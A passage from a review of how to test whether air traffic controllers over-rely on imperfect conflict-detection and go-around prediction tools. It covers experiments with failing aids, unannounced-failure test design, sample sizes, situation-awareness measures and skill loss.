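A test of whether people follow a tool's wrong advice does not measure whether they notice a problem when the tool stays silent. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, counted over-reliance only when people switched from their own answer to a computer's wrong one, and it lists this as a limitation. People in such a test always have advice to question, whereas a silent tool gives a controller no reason to stop and think.

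With the tools controllers use now, failure to flag a conflict is a more pressing problem than bad advice. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes these tools as identifying possible conflicts and predicting flight paths without suggesting what to do. A few systems do suggest headings.

Wrong advice will matter more if tools that propose solutions become common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The task was data annotation, which is very different from air traffic control, but rejecting a suggested heading also takes extra effort because the controller has to find another.

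### How over-reliance develops

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), gives the most widely accepted explanation, which is that both kinds of error stem from how people divide their attention.

People usually notice when an automated system fails if watching it is their only task. They miss more failures when they also have manual tasks, because those clearly need their attention and the automated one doesn't seem to. A controller who talks to pilots and agrees handovers while watching a conflict-detection tool is in this position.

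High but imperfect reliability makes the problem worse. Someone who checks a good tool almost always finds that it was right, so checking seems like wasted effort. A more reliable tool also gives the controller fewer reminders that it can fail. Suppose a controller deals with 20 conflicts per shift. A tool that detects 99% of them misses one about every five shifts, while a tool that detects 99.9% misses one about every 50 shifts.

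Over-reliance grows during long periods without a failure, because each time the controller skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one seems safer. Parasuraman and Manzey found over-reliance among experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not remove it and instructions do not reliably prevent it. This weakens SafeOPS's argument that training and written guidance would keep controllers from taking the absence of a warning to mean that the aircraft will land.

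The theory's prediction for a go-around tool is unclear, though. The SafeOPS tool misses most go-arounds, so controllers would often see it fail and might never trust it. But nearly every aircraft without a warning lands, so checking would rarely seem worth the effort. Only an experiment can show whether the missed go-arounds or the routine landings shape controllers' habits.

### Experiments with failing aids

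In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected to find over-reliance but mostly did not. They gave 40 university students a two-hour task on a simulated radar display, with 16 aircraft moving along two flight paths. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. For half the students, a message on the screen pointed out these pairs. This aid caught 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end.

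When the aid worked, students who had it found the aircraft 6.6 seconds after an alert on average. Those without it needed 19.8 seconds in the first hour and 30.4 in the second.

When the aid failed, the students who had it noticed 35 of 40 pairs, and the unaided students noticed 36 of the same 40. Everyone noticed the first failure, but the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average, while the unaided students took 14.1. By the last failure, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

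Thackray and Touchstone conclude that the results did not support their hypothesis, but the response times are less reassuring than the counts. The gap in response times closed because the unaided students slowed down as they tired, while the aided students stayed about as slow as before. The aided students had seen no more than half a dozen events of any kind before the first failure, and the researchers had told them that the aid would miss a few pairs and that backing it up was an important part of their task. They still took twice as long as the unaided students to respond to that failure, although a few very slow responses account for much of the difference.

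Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers on simulated "free flight" traffic, in which pilots and controllers share decisions about separation. In the first experiment, a reliable conflict-detection aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

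This is the comparison an assessor needs, because it covers the same event with and without the tool. It shows that professionals can become worse at noticing a conflict when they have an aid. Because it concerns a single conflict, it gives little indication of how often that would happen.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, examined whether the type of error an aid makes affects controllers' performance. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. With an imperfect aid, their performance dropped significantly. It tended to be worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, but this difference was marginal.

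In a 2010 paper by the same two researchers, certified controllers used one aid that caught 67% of conflicts and gave no false alarms, and another that caught every conflict but was right in only 75% of its warnings. Rein and colleagues included the paper in their pooled analysis and expressed each aid's effect as the difference from manual performance divided by the spread of the scores. The aid that gave false alarms improved performance moderately (0.49), while the aid that missed conflicts made almost no difference (0.07).

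Even if the overall effect is close to zero, controllers may have handled some conflicts better because the aid warned them and others worse because it did not.

*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) studied an aid that also suggested solutions to conflicts. Twelve people worked in medium traffic and 12 in heavy traffic. Each worked without the aid, with a reliable version and with two unreliable versions, which differed in how much time they allowed before a secondary conflict. The aid improved performance and reduced workload in both traffic levels, even when it was unreliable, and did not reduce situation awareness.

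### Why the results differ

Metzger and Parasuraman looked at a conflict that the aid handled badly, while Trapsilawati and colleagues compared overall performance, so both studies can be right. Suppose controllers detect 80% of conflicts by hand. An aid flags 90% of conflicts, and controllers then notice 98% of those it flags but only 50% of the rest. Out of 100 conflicts, they notice about 93 with the aid and 80 without it. They are much worse at finding the conflicts that the aid misses, but the barrier is stronger overall.

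An assessor needs both figures. The overall figure shows whether the barrier is stronger at the reliability tested. Putting the figure for missed conflicts into the miss-rate formula shows what would happen if the tool became less reliable, for example in unusual weather.

Whether people expect the automation to fail also matters. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that their students stayed attentive because they saw themselves as the computer's backup. Rein and colleagues pooled only studies in which people had experienced the automation's errors in training or at least knew it could make them. Their break-even reliability of 65% therefore applies to people who expect failures, and is weak evidence about a controller who has gone months without seeing one.

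Over-reliance may also depend on the participants and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and gained by finishing quickly. All four studies without over-reliance used experts on work that fitted their jobs. When studies of experts doing their real tasks did find over-reliance, the evidence was much weaker. This is a good reason not to apply results from students directly to controllers, but it doesn't rule out Metzger and Parasuraman's finding, because their participants were experienced controllers doing a version of their own job.

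Questionnaires about trust can't replace a test of behaviour. In the study by Trapsilawati and colleagues, people trusted the unreliable aid less but depended on it just as much. When the aid was imperfect, Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers felt more confident about working without it, yet their performance with it dropped. An assessor who asked only about attitudes might have concluded that these people were suitably cautious.

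### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on failures. In it, 204 students trained to find conflicts by hand. Half then used an aid that highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the other half used automation that resolved conflicts by itself. Over three half-hour sessions, both systems handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the same six.

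When the automation missed a conflict, students with the highlighting aid resolved it faster than students whose system normally resolved conflicts for them. This supports keeping controllers involved in the decision, as they are with a tool that only predicts. But neither group did the main sessions without automation, so the experiment can't show how the highlighting aid compares with no aid. The systems also failed twice every half hour, far too often for a failure to surprise the students.

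The students resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed when they reported more workload or fatigue than usual, and more of them when they trusted the automation more than usual. However, an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that increased trust made people slower to step in. These mixed results are another reason to measure directly how people respond to a failure.

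Few recent studies of learned tools have tested controllers in this way. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* compared experienced controllers with students on workload, acceptance and willingness to use AI systems. The students thought AI would affect their performance more than the experienced controllers did, and were more willing to use it. This suggests that experienced controllers may approach a new tool more cautiously, but it doesn't show how they would behave after a year in which the tool had seldom been wrong.

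The European project JARVIS tested an AI assistant for resolving conflicts during a five-day session in March 2025, according to ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university that hosted the session. Unmanned Airspace reports that eight controllers took part. A session like this can reveal bad advice and an awkward display, but eight people are too few to show that controllers would rarely overlook a failure, even if all eight noticed one.

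*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* included malfunctions in a simulated en-route sector with more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at once. Participants worked for eight minutes with extra automation, eight with the tools now in normal use, and eight with the extra automation malfunctioning. This tests how people cope with a fault in heavy traffic rather than over-reliance, because eight minutes of correct operation is too short to build the habit of not checking.

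In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers commented aloud as they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. One program follows rules and the other searches for efficient routes, so neither uses machine learning. The displays marked the aircraft that had influenced each decision, which helped the controllers find mistakes. For instance, one program treated a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead, although it was catching up at only 12 knots.

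One controller described becoming steadily more negative about a program after it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, so people can lower their trust when they see mistakes. But the controllers in these sessions had no task except judging the programs, and the theory predicts that people notice failures best under those conditions.

### How British controllers use their tools

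Fieldwork in Britain offers the best argument that laboratory studies exaggerate over-reliance. Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers at work and trainees in simulators. They describe trust as having "contours", meaning controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others. One controller considered a tool "spot on" about 90% of the time, but was careful in situations where it had misled them before.

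Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, explain how controllers decide when to check a tool's output. Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual situations a tool handles badly. They also know something about how the tool works, and compare its output with that of other tools when they have doubts. They are trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision.

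Carvell and colleagues explain that the basic British course for en-route controllers teaches another safeguard, which is to leave aircraft on paths that will stay safe without further instructions. A controller who does this consistently creates fewer conflicts for a tool to miss.

These habits could explain why controllers manage well with imperfect tools. Students in an experiment have no colleagues to warn them about a tool's weaknesses, and they use it for hours rather than years. The fieldwork also gives a reason to expect that controllers would adapt to a go-around predictor that often fails to warn them.

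Interviews and observation are good for finding out which failures controllers know about and how they work around them, but poor at revealing rare failures that nobody notices. If a controller overlooks a tool's mistake and the aircraft happen to pass safely, the controller has nothing to report in an interview. Controllers may also describe what their training tells them to do, even if they do it less often when busy.

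Observers are unlikely to see such a failure. Suppose a tool silently misses one conflict in every 2,000 hours of a controller's work, and controllers catch nine out of ten of these. An observer who watched for 200 hours would have about a 10% chance of seeing any silent failure, and a 1% chance of seeing one that the controller also missed. The observer could accurately describe careful work during those hours and still learn almost nothing about the miss rate.

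Controllers also have to learn where a tool is weak. They can be wary of situations that have already caused trouble, but a software update or a new traffic pattern may create a weakness that no one has seen before. A test should therefore include a kind of failure that controllers have not learned to expect.

### Designing a test with unannounced failures

The assessor should begin with real events that the tool missed when it ran on recorded flights, because invented failures may be much easier to notice. One group of controllers then works with the tool and another without it, and both face the same event in the same traffic. The second group's results show how hard the event is to notice without the tool.

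The controllers should receive the same training they would get in service, including honest information about the tool's accuracy. The assessor should not tell them that a failure will occur during the test. If the assessor reminds them just before the session to watch for failures, the test measures how well they can check the tool when they try, not how often they check it in ordinary work. The controllers can agree beforehand to a study that withholds some details, and hear the full explanation afterwards.

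The failure also has to be rare enough to surprise the controllers. If a conflict-detection tool misses 1% of conflicts and the simulation contains ten an hour, the controllers should work for about ten hours on average before the first miss. False alarms should continue at their normal rate, because removing them would make the tool seem better than it is. Several sessions spread over weeks would be more realistic than one long day, and an assessor could include them in the simulator training that controllers already do.

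The SafeOPS tool gives no warning before most go-arounds, so a long period without a missed one would be unrealistic. Controllers should see several go-arounds without a warning among hundreds of ordinary landings. The assessor should check whether controllers are slower to notice a go-around after weeks in which nearly every aircraft without a warning has landed. Because go-arounds are so rare, the assessor may need to let controllers get used to the tool in a real tower, with its warnings displayed under close supervision, before testing them in simulation.

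Traffic should be busy enough that checking the tool competes with other work, because a controller with only two aircraft on the screen can easily watch both. The assessor should also recruit from several watches (teams of controllers who work their shifts together), because Procter and Rouncefield found that different watches use the same tool in different ways.

Before the first run, the assessor should define what counts as noticing. For a conflict, this might be an instruction given in time for the pilots to prevent the loss of separation. The assessor should also record how long the controller took to act after the conflict first became detectable. Eye tracking can help show whether a controller who missed a conflict ever looked at the two aircraft.

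A tool that suggests solutions needs a separate test in which it gives wrong advice. The unaided group should face the same conflict, because some controllers may choose the bad solution unprompted. If 5% of unaided controllers turn the aircraft the wrong way and 20% do so when the tool suggests it, the advice accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points.

The assessor can add another failure later to check whether the first made people more careful, since it may not. General Aviation News (2009) quotes a researcher who expected one failure to make participants in a simulated control task more cautious. Those with higher levels of automation were still slower to detect the next failure. In 1998, the National Research Council recommended that specialists have a simulation facility for studying how people respond to rare, unexpected events.

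### How many controllers a test needs

Each controller can be surprised by a first failure only once, so a test with 30 controllers gives 30 results. Even if all 30 notice the failure, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. At a miss rate of 9.5%, each controller would have a 90.5% chance of noticing, and the chance that all 30 notice would be 0.905³⁰, or 5%.

For n controllers and no misses, the highest miss rate compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level is:

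**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

This is close to 3 divided by n once n is larger than about 30. A single miss raises the limit considerably.

| Controllers tested | Upper limit if none misses the failure | Upper limit if one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

Whether a small test is enough depends on how often the tool fails. In the earlier example, where the tool misses 5% of events, the barrier weakens only if controllers miss more than about 18% of the events that come without a warning. If sixteen controllers were tested and all of them noticed the failure, that would be enough to rule out a miss rate that high for that type of event.

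With the SafeOPS tool's low recall, the same illustration gives a limit of just over 1.2%, so the assessor would need about 240 controllers without a single miss. Even if controllers missed 1% of events, the same as without the tool, there would be only a 9% chance that all 240 would catch the failure. A test that could reliably distinguish 1% from 1.2% would need more than 10,000 first failures, so no simulation with real controllers could settle the question by counting misses.

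Comparing two groups also takes many people. Suppose controllers miss 10% of a set of hard events without the tool and 30% with it. The assessor needs about 62 controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 200 in each if the tool raises the rate only to 20%. Thackray and Touchstone had 20 people in each group. At the last failure, five aided students and four unaided ones missed the pair. That result is compatible with the aid raising the miss rate by about 30 percentage points or lowering it by about 20, so it is weak evidence that the aid did no harm.

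Response times provide more information than counts of misses when the group is small, because every controller who notices the event adds a measurement. At the first failure in that experiment, nobody in either group missed the pair, but the aided students took twice as long to respond. An assessor can use a computer simulation to find the delay that would cancel the tool's benefit, then compare the measured delay with it. If five extra seconds would cause a loss of separation, a delay of 14 seconds is a serious finding even if every controller eventually noticed.

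Using several failures per controller gives more data, but the later ones no longer test how controllers respond to a surprise, and one inattentive person can account for several misses. The assessor should report the first failures separately and treat the later ones as evidence of how controllers adapt. Providers that use the same tool could run the same test and pool their first failures if their traffic and working methods are similar enough to make the results comparable.

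## Testing for changed attention and awareness

A test with unannounced failures can surprise each controller only once. A tool can change where controllers look in every minute of a session, so an assessor can measure this effect with far fewer people. The results also help to explain why a controller missed a conflict. The controller may have been looking elsewhere, or may have seen both aircraft without working out where they were heading. Situation awareness, which controllers call "having the picture", is a controller's grasp of where the traffic is, what it is doing and what it will do next.

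### How a tool redirects attention

A conflict-detection tool draws the controller's attention to the aircraft it flags. That helps if the controller had overlooked them. If the warning is false, or the controller has already dealt with the conflict, checking it uses time that should have gone to other traffic. If the tool flags 40 pairs an hour and the controller looks at each for 15 seconds, the checks take ten minutes of every hour. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tracked controllers' eyes during their competence checks. They concluded that examining the tool's conflicts may reduce the time controllers spend looking for conflicts themselves, and called the problem far from resolved.

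A tool can also take over some of the scanning. Controllers scan the display to find conflicts, but in doing so they also learn about aircraft that are not in conflict, which they need to know about when they choose a heading. In heavy traffic, the time saved may matter more than the lost knowledge. In light traffic, controllers have time to scan anyway, so the tool helps less.

The controller also has to monitor the tool itself. This takes little attention if the tool's output appears next to the aircraft on the radar display and replaces something else, such as a paper strip. It takes more if the controller has to look away to a separate window.

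The SafeOPS tool would warn a tower about once every four days, so controllers would spend almost no time on its warnings. An assessor should check whether controllers look less often at arriving aircraft that have no warning, rather than measure the time they spend on warnings.

### What eye tracking can show

The most detailed eye-tracking evidence on conflict tools comes from *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002). Sixteen certified US controllers took turns as the radar controller, who talks to the pilots, and the data controller, who assists and also monitors the radar. They worked with paper strips, an electronic aircraft list that indicated conflicts, or a full conflict probe that also let them try out new routes. The eye-tracking analysis covers the data controllers.

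With paper strips, the data controllers looked at the radar display more than at the screen used for the tool. With the full probe, they looked at the tool more than at the radar, and each look at the tool lasted longer. The radar controller therefore had less help watching the radar. In heavier traffic, data controllers shifted some attention back to the radar. They made little use of the route-testing function. All of them were new to the tool, so experienced users might need to look at it less.

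The experiment also shows that measuring awareness can distort the measurement of attention. Questions about awareness appeared on the same screen as the tool, so 10 to 15% of looks fell on that screen even when the tool was off. The comparison between conditions is still valid, but the figures overstate the time spent looking at the tool itself.

Where people look does not always match what they notice. In a simulation, Li and Li, in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, used eye tracking and machine learning to distinguish between the ways people fail to detect a warning, who may be blind to it, look at it without seeing it, or misinterpret it. People can also notice something without looking straight at it, because they take in some information through peripheral vision.

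A long look is just as hard to interpret. Willems and Heiney cite research in which controllers started taking longer looks at an aircraft up to 40 seconds before speaking to its pilots, probably because they were planning the instruction. A controller who is confused by the display could also take longer looks.

Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, trained software to recognise different kinds of detection failure from eye movements. The best version had a precision of 80%, so about one in five of its classifications was wrong. They also found that continuous warnings made people less aware of the warnings themselves but better at projecting what would happen next, a trade-off that a single score for "attention" would not show.

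An assessor should count looks at flagged aircraft, unflagged aircraft and the tool separately, and record the longest time each aircraft went without a look. The average number of looks per hour is the same for a controller who looks at an aircraft every five minutes and one who looks 12 times in the first 20 minutes and then not at all for 40 minutes.

### Asking controllers about the traffic

To measure awareness more directly, researchers question controllers during a simulation. In one method, they freeze the simulation, hide the display and ask where the aircraft were, which way they were heading and what instructions each had received. This tests memory, so a controller who knows where to find information but doesn't remember it gets no credit. The interruption can also disturb the work that follows.

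In the other method, controllers answer questions while the simulation keeps running and the display stays visible. Those who know the situation should answer sooner because they already know the answer or know where to look.

In *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*, Edwards, Homola and colleagues give an example question from a NASA simulation: "Will more than 3 aircraft leave your sector in the next minute?" Suppose the controller clicks "yes" after six seconds. If four aircraft then leave, the answer is correct and the six seconds count toward that controller's average response time. If only three leave, the answer is wrong, so it lowers the accuracy score and the six seconds are left out of the average.

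With yes-or-no questions, guessing inflates the accuracy score. If controllers guess whenever they don't know, half of their guesses will be right, and the share of answers they really knew is:

**share known = 2 × share correct − 1**

A score of 75% therefore means that they knew only half of the answers. If the score falls from 78% to 75%, the share of answers they knew falls by six percentage points, from 56% to 50%.

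Response times are also ambiguous. In the NASA simulation, controllers answered on-screen questions more slowly as their workload rose, but faster again at the highest workload. Edwards and colleagues suggest that they were clicking quickly to clear the question from the screen.

EUROCONTROL tried to solve this problem by adding expert judgement. In the method described in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* (Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson, 2003), an experienced controller asks a question about every five minutes and rates its operational importance. This expert then marks the answer as incorrect, OK or correct, and the response time as too short, OK or too long. A very quick answer may be a lucky guess, and a slow one may just mean the controller was busy with something more urgent. In the example above, if the fourth aircraft left five seconds after the minute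 was up, the computer would mark "yes" as wrong, but an expert could accept it. However, the score now depends on the expert, who should preferably not know which result the tool's developers hope for.

About a third of EUROCONTROL's questions concern information shown by the tool. For a predictive tool, the assessor also needs to compare controllers' answers about flagged aircraft with their answers about unflagged ones. Suppose controllers answer 75% of questions correctly without the tool. With it, they answer 90% correctly for flagged aircraft and 60% for the rest. If half the questions are about flagged aircraft, the average is still 75%, although controllers now know less about the aircraft that the tool might have missed. Asking about an aircraft also draws the controller's attention to it, so these questions should not concern a conflict that the assessor is about to use as a test.

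### Ratings and questionnaires

Workload ratings are the easiest measure to collect. The NASA controllers gave theirs by clicking on a number every three minutes. These ratings show how busy people feel, which matters for staffing, but a controller who has stopped checking part of the traffic may feel less busy too.

Controllers answer EUROCONTROL's ten-item awareness questionnaire after each run. Some items cover specific signs of trouble, such as an unexpected call from an aircraft, too much focus on one problem, or forgetting to transfer an aircraft to the next sector. Three concern the tool, including one on whether the controller paid too much attention to how it was working. The last item is an overall rating of awareness.

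The specific items are more useful than the overall rating because an assessor can check some of the answers against recordings. One instructor consulted by Jeannot and colleagues thought controllers might deny having been surprised. The team had not yet been able to validate the questionnaire or the live questions in real-time simulations.

EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003) describes a separate questionnaire on trust. Evaluators need to compare its score with the tool's actual accuracy, because high trust in an inaccurate tool is dangerous. In Willems and Heiney's simulation, controllers trusted the tool less in heavy traffic, although the software was the same.

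### NASA's studies of detection and resolution

In May 2015, NASA tested whether controllers resolve conflicts worse when software detects the conflicts for them. Eight retired en-route controllers, with an average of 25 years' experience, each worked a high-altitude sector alone. Traffic peaked at either 18 aircraft, which was normal at the time, or 22.

In one condition, controllers found and resolved the conflicts themselves. In the other, the radar display hid all traffic until the software detected a conflict. It then showed every aircraft, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and hid them again once no conflict remained. Hiding the traffic is much more extreme than what any real tool does, but it isolates the effect of not having watched the traffic.

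In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues measured the time from detecting a conflict to giving an instruction. Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 49% of cases when the software detected the conflict, and in 59% when they detected it themselves. In the heavier traffic, the figures were 51% and 64%.

In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues found that the gap almost disappeared when they left out the 20-minute runs and analysed only the 60-minute ones.

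| 60-minute runs | Software detects | Controller detects |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction within 30 seconds | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to instruction | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Workload, normal traffic (scale of 1–6) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Workload, heavier traffic (scale of 1–6) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Questions answered correctly, normal traffic | 75% | 78% |
| Questions answered correctly, heavier traffic | 70% | 74% |
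| Average time to correct answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

The differences in workload and the time to a correct answer were statistically significant. The differences in accuracy and the average time to an instruction were not, so the 23-second advantage for software detection may be due to chance.

NASA's timing method probably favoured controllers who detected conflicts themselves. For them, timing started when they typed in that they had found a conflict, and by then they might already have been thinking about a solution. When the software detected the conflicts, timing started as soon as the traffic appeared, so it included the time controllers sometimes needed to untangle overlapping aircraft labels before they could do anything else.

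A quicker instruction is also not always a better one. Screen recordings showed that controllers who had been watching the traffic sometimes waited on purpose so that an instruction would fit into a larger plan. Controllers who saw only the conflicts tended to "see and fix". This was partly due to the display. Aircraft vanished once their conflict was resolved, so a controller who had turned one off its route had to switch the picture on by hand to turn it back. Changing the aircraft's level instead avoided this step.

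The time from detection does not show how early the conflict was detected. Controllers gave many instructions with less than 200 seconds left before the predicted loss of separation when they found the conflicts themselves, but very few when the software found them. The barrier may be stronger if the software finds a conflict a minute sooner, even if controllers need ten more seconds to understand it.

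The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that controllers resolve conflicts worse when software detects them. It gives stronger evidence that they put in less effort and choose simpler solutions. With eight controllers, it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

NASA had run a companion study two months earlier, in which eight former controllers always detected conflicts themselves while software took over different parts of their other work. Edwards and colleagues report that workload was lowest, at 3.1 on a five-point scale, when detection was the controllers' only task. In that condition, they took an average of 340 seconds to identify a conflict after both aircraft's labels became visible. When they also accepted aircraft from neighbouring sectors and handed them on, workload rose to 3.5 but the average time fell to 282 seconds.

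Routine handovers may help controllers stay aware of the traffic, since each one puts them in contact with an aircraft. Controllers also answered the awareness questions more slowly when they only had to detect conflicts, which fits this explanation. Edwards and colleagues offer another explanation, that controllers with time to spare may wait to see whether two aircraft really are in conflict. Under either explanation, the lower workload is not a sign of better detection.

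### Brain and eye measures with newer tools

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, published in January 2026, measured workload with scalp electrodes in 11 experts and 10 students while software suggested solutions to conflicts. The workload index, which rises with mental effort, compares slow brain rhythms at the front of the head with a faster rhythm further back. One display showed only the suggested paths and instructions, and the other also marked safe areas to fly in green and unsafe areas in red.

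The workload index was lower with the coloured areas for both experts and students. The effect was statistically significant but accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the index, most of which came from differences between people. In interviews, experts worried that the colours would clutter the display, hide important information and narrow their attention to one problem. Workload could fall even if this happened, and the experiment measured awareness only through the participants' own ratings. It also had no condition without suggestions, so it can't show how working with the software compares with controllers' current work. The software used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines possible solutions and keeps the better ones, rather than machine learning.

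Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues, in *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, recorded 18 controllers in light, moderate and heavy traffic to see whether software could estimate workload from their eye movements. This would avoid interrupting controllers with questions. An assessor should be careful with such estimates because a new tool changes eye movements directly. Software trained on data from controllers working without the tool might report a change in workload when only the scanning pattern has changed.

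### When the measures disagree

Workload ratings alone are not enough to judge a tool. In the NASA detection study, the arrangement with the best workload ratings was also the one in which controllers were slowest to find conflicts. By contrast, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. Both patterns make sense, since people can lose track when they have too much or too little to do.

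Willems and Heiney found that more automation generally lowered controllers' awareness and raised their workload, although awareness was lowest on some measures with the limited version of the tool. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated controllers as better with more automation.

Controllers' own ratings can also differ from their measured awareness. People rate their awareness from what they noticed, so an aircraft they overlooked does not lower the score. The same weakness applies to the SafeOPS controllers' expectation that awareness would improve slightly. SA Technologies lists a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley on this mismatch between rated and measured awareness.

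The decision should rest on how often and how early controllers act on real events, with separate results for events the tool does not flag. Awareness is only a partial guide to how well controllers do this. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies from various fields, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. A correlation of 0.4, for example, would leave 84% of the variation in performance unexplained.

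Awareness scores are still useful because they can reveal a problem that is unlikely to show up as a missed conflict in a small test. If controllers know less about unflagged aircraft but still act on every conflict in time, the assessor has not shown that the barrier is weaker. The next step is to stage unannounced failures among those aircraft, in heavier traffic and with more controllers. If controllers act later on unflagged conflicts, the assessor should count that as harm, even if workload, trust and self-rated awareness have all improved, and weigh it against the conflicts the tool helps them catch.

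## Testing for skill loss

Controllers can lose the skill of finding conflicts unaided over months or years of leaving the search to a conflict-detection tool. If the tool is then switched off, they will look for conflicts but find them late or overlook them. This differs from over-reliance, in which controllers still have the skill and will start looking again once the tool is off.

An assessor can tell skill loss from over-reliance by removing the tool for a run and telling controllers beforehand. If they detect conflicts as well as they did before the tool was introduced, they still have the skill, and any extra misses with the tool on have another cause, such as over-reliance. If they do worse, they have probably lost skill.

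Lost skill does some harm every day, because even a controller who checks carefully will find fewer of the conflicts that the tool misses. It matters most when the tool fails in heavy traffic. The National Research Council compares the time controllers need to recover from a failure with the time available given the traffic. For example, controllers might once have needed 60 seconds and had 90. After some years, they might need 80 seconds because they are out of practice, and have only 70 because the tool has allowed more aircraft into the sector.

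A yearly average can hide skill loss. Suppose extra traffic has doubled the number of conflicts, as in the earlier example. If the unaided miss rate has also doubled, from 1% to 2%, then when the tool fails, controllers will miss about four times as many conflicts per hour as they did before it existed. Nine hours of failures a year would barely change the annual figure, so the assessor should report those hours separately.

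### Which skills fade fastest

Controllers who use a predictive tool still practise routine manual and verbal tasks every day, such as giving instructions in standard wording, listening for wrong readbacks and entering levels into the system. The tool takes over mental projection, or working out where aircraft will be in several minutes. If it also suggests solutions, it takes over part of the planning. It may also introduce procedures that controllers need only when it fails.

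*The risk of Skill Degradation during the Covid-19 Crisis for Austro Control* (Vink, 2020) reviews more than 30 works and ranks skills by how soon they fade without use. Vink wrote it for Austria's air traffic provider at the start of the pandemic.

| Skill | Time without use before it fades |
|---|---|
| Recently learned procedures | 2 weeks to 2 months or more |
| Large or rarely used procedures, such as managing a stack of waiting aircraft | 3 to 6 months or more |
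| Muscle memory for controls and displays | 6 to 9 months or more |
| Core job skills | 12 months or more |

The ranking draws on military and medical research and on Vink's experience as a naval commander. Vink did not test any controllers.

EASA's *Safety Issue Report* (2021) similarly rates procedures with many steps as the most easily lost, and expects complex skills to last if people have practised them thoroughly. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles and found that people lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones. After more than a year without use, performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower than just after training, which would put the average person below about 92% of the original scores.

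These findings support conflicting predictions about mental projection, which is cognitive but also very well practised. The amount of earlier practice may explain the difference, since most of the studies Vink reviewed follow people who had only recently learned a skill. Projection probably fades slowly in a controller with 20 years of unaided work and faster in one who qualified last year.

Speed and accuracy can also fade at different rates. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pools 457 reports on skills with a physical component, estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If controllers follow the same pattern, they could still answer quickly but choose the wrong pair of aircraft, and an assessor who measured only response times would miss much of the loss.

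Controllers who use a predictive tool still watch and direct traffic, so they should lose skill more slowly than people who stop work altogether. How much practice they lose depends on the tool's recall, which is the share of events it flags in advance. If a tool flags 95% of conflicts, controllers find only one in 20 themselves. The SafeOPS predictor misses most go-arounds, so tower controllers would still get most of the practice they get now.

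### Controllers trained only with the tool

A trainee who always has the tool may never learn to project traffic well unaided. Retesting can't show this as a decline because there is no earlier skill level to compare with. The assessor needs scores on the same simulator exercises from trainees who reached the same stage before the tool was introduced.

This problem grows as staff retire. If a centre replaces 5% of its controllers each year, and newcomers are as likely to leave as anyone else, then after ten years about 40% of its controllers will have trained only with the tool. A test of only experienced controllers could show no skill loss even as the centre as a whole became less able to work without the tool.

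IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, opposes licences that would authorise controllers to work solely on the basis of the automation. A provider can avoid the problem by having trainees qualify without the tool before they learn to use it. This lengthens training, and newly qualified controllers will still need practice, because their skills are the most likely to fade.

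### What is known about controllers

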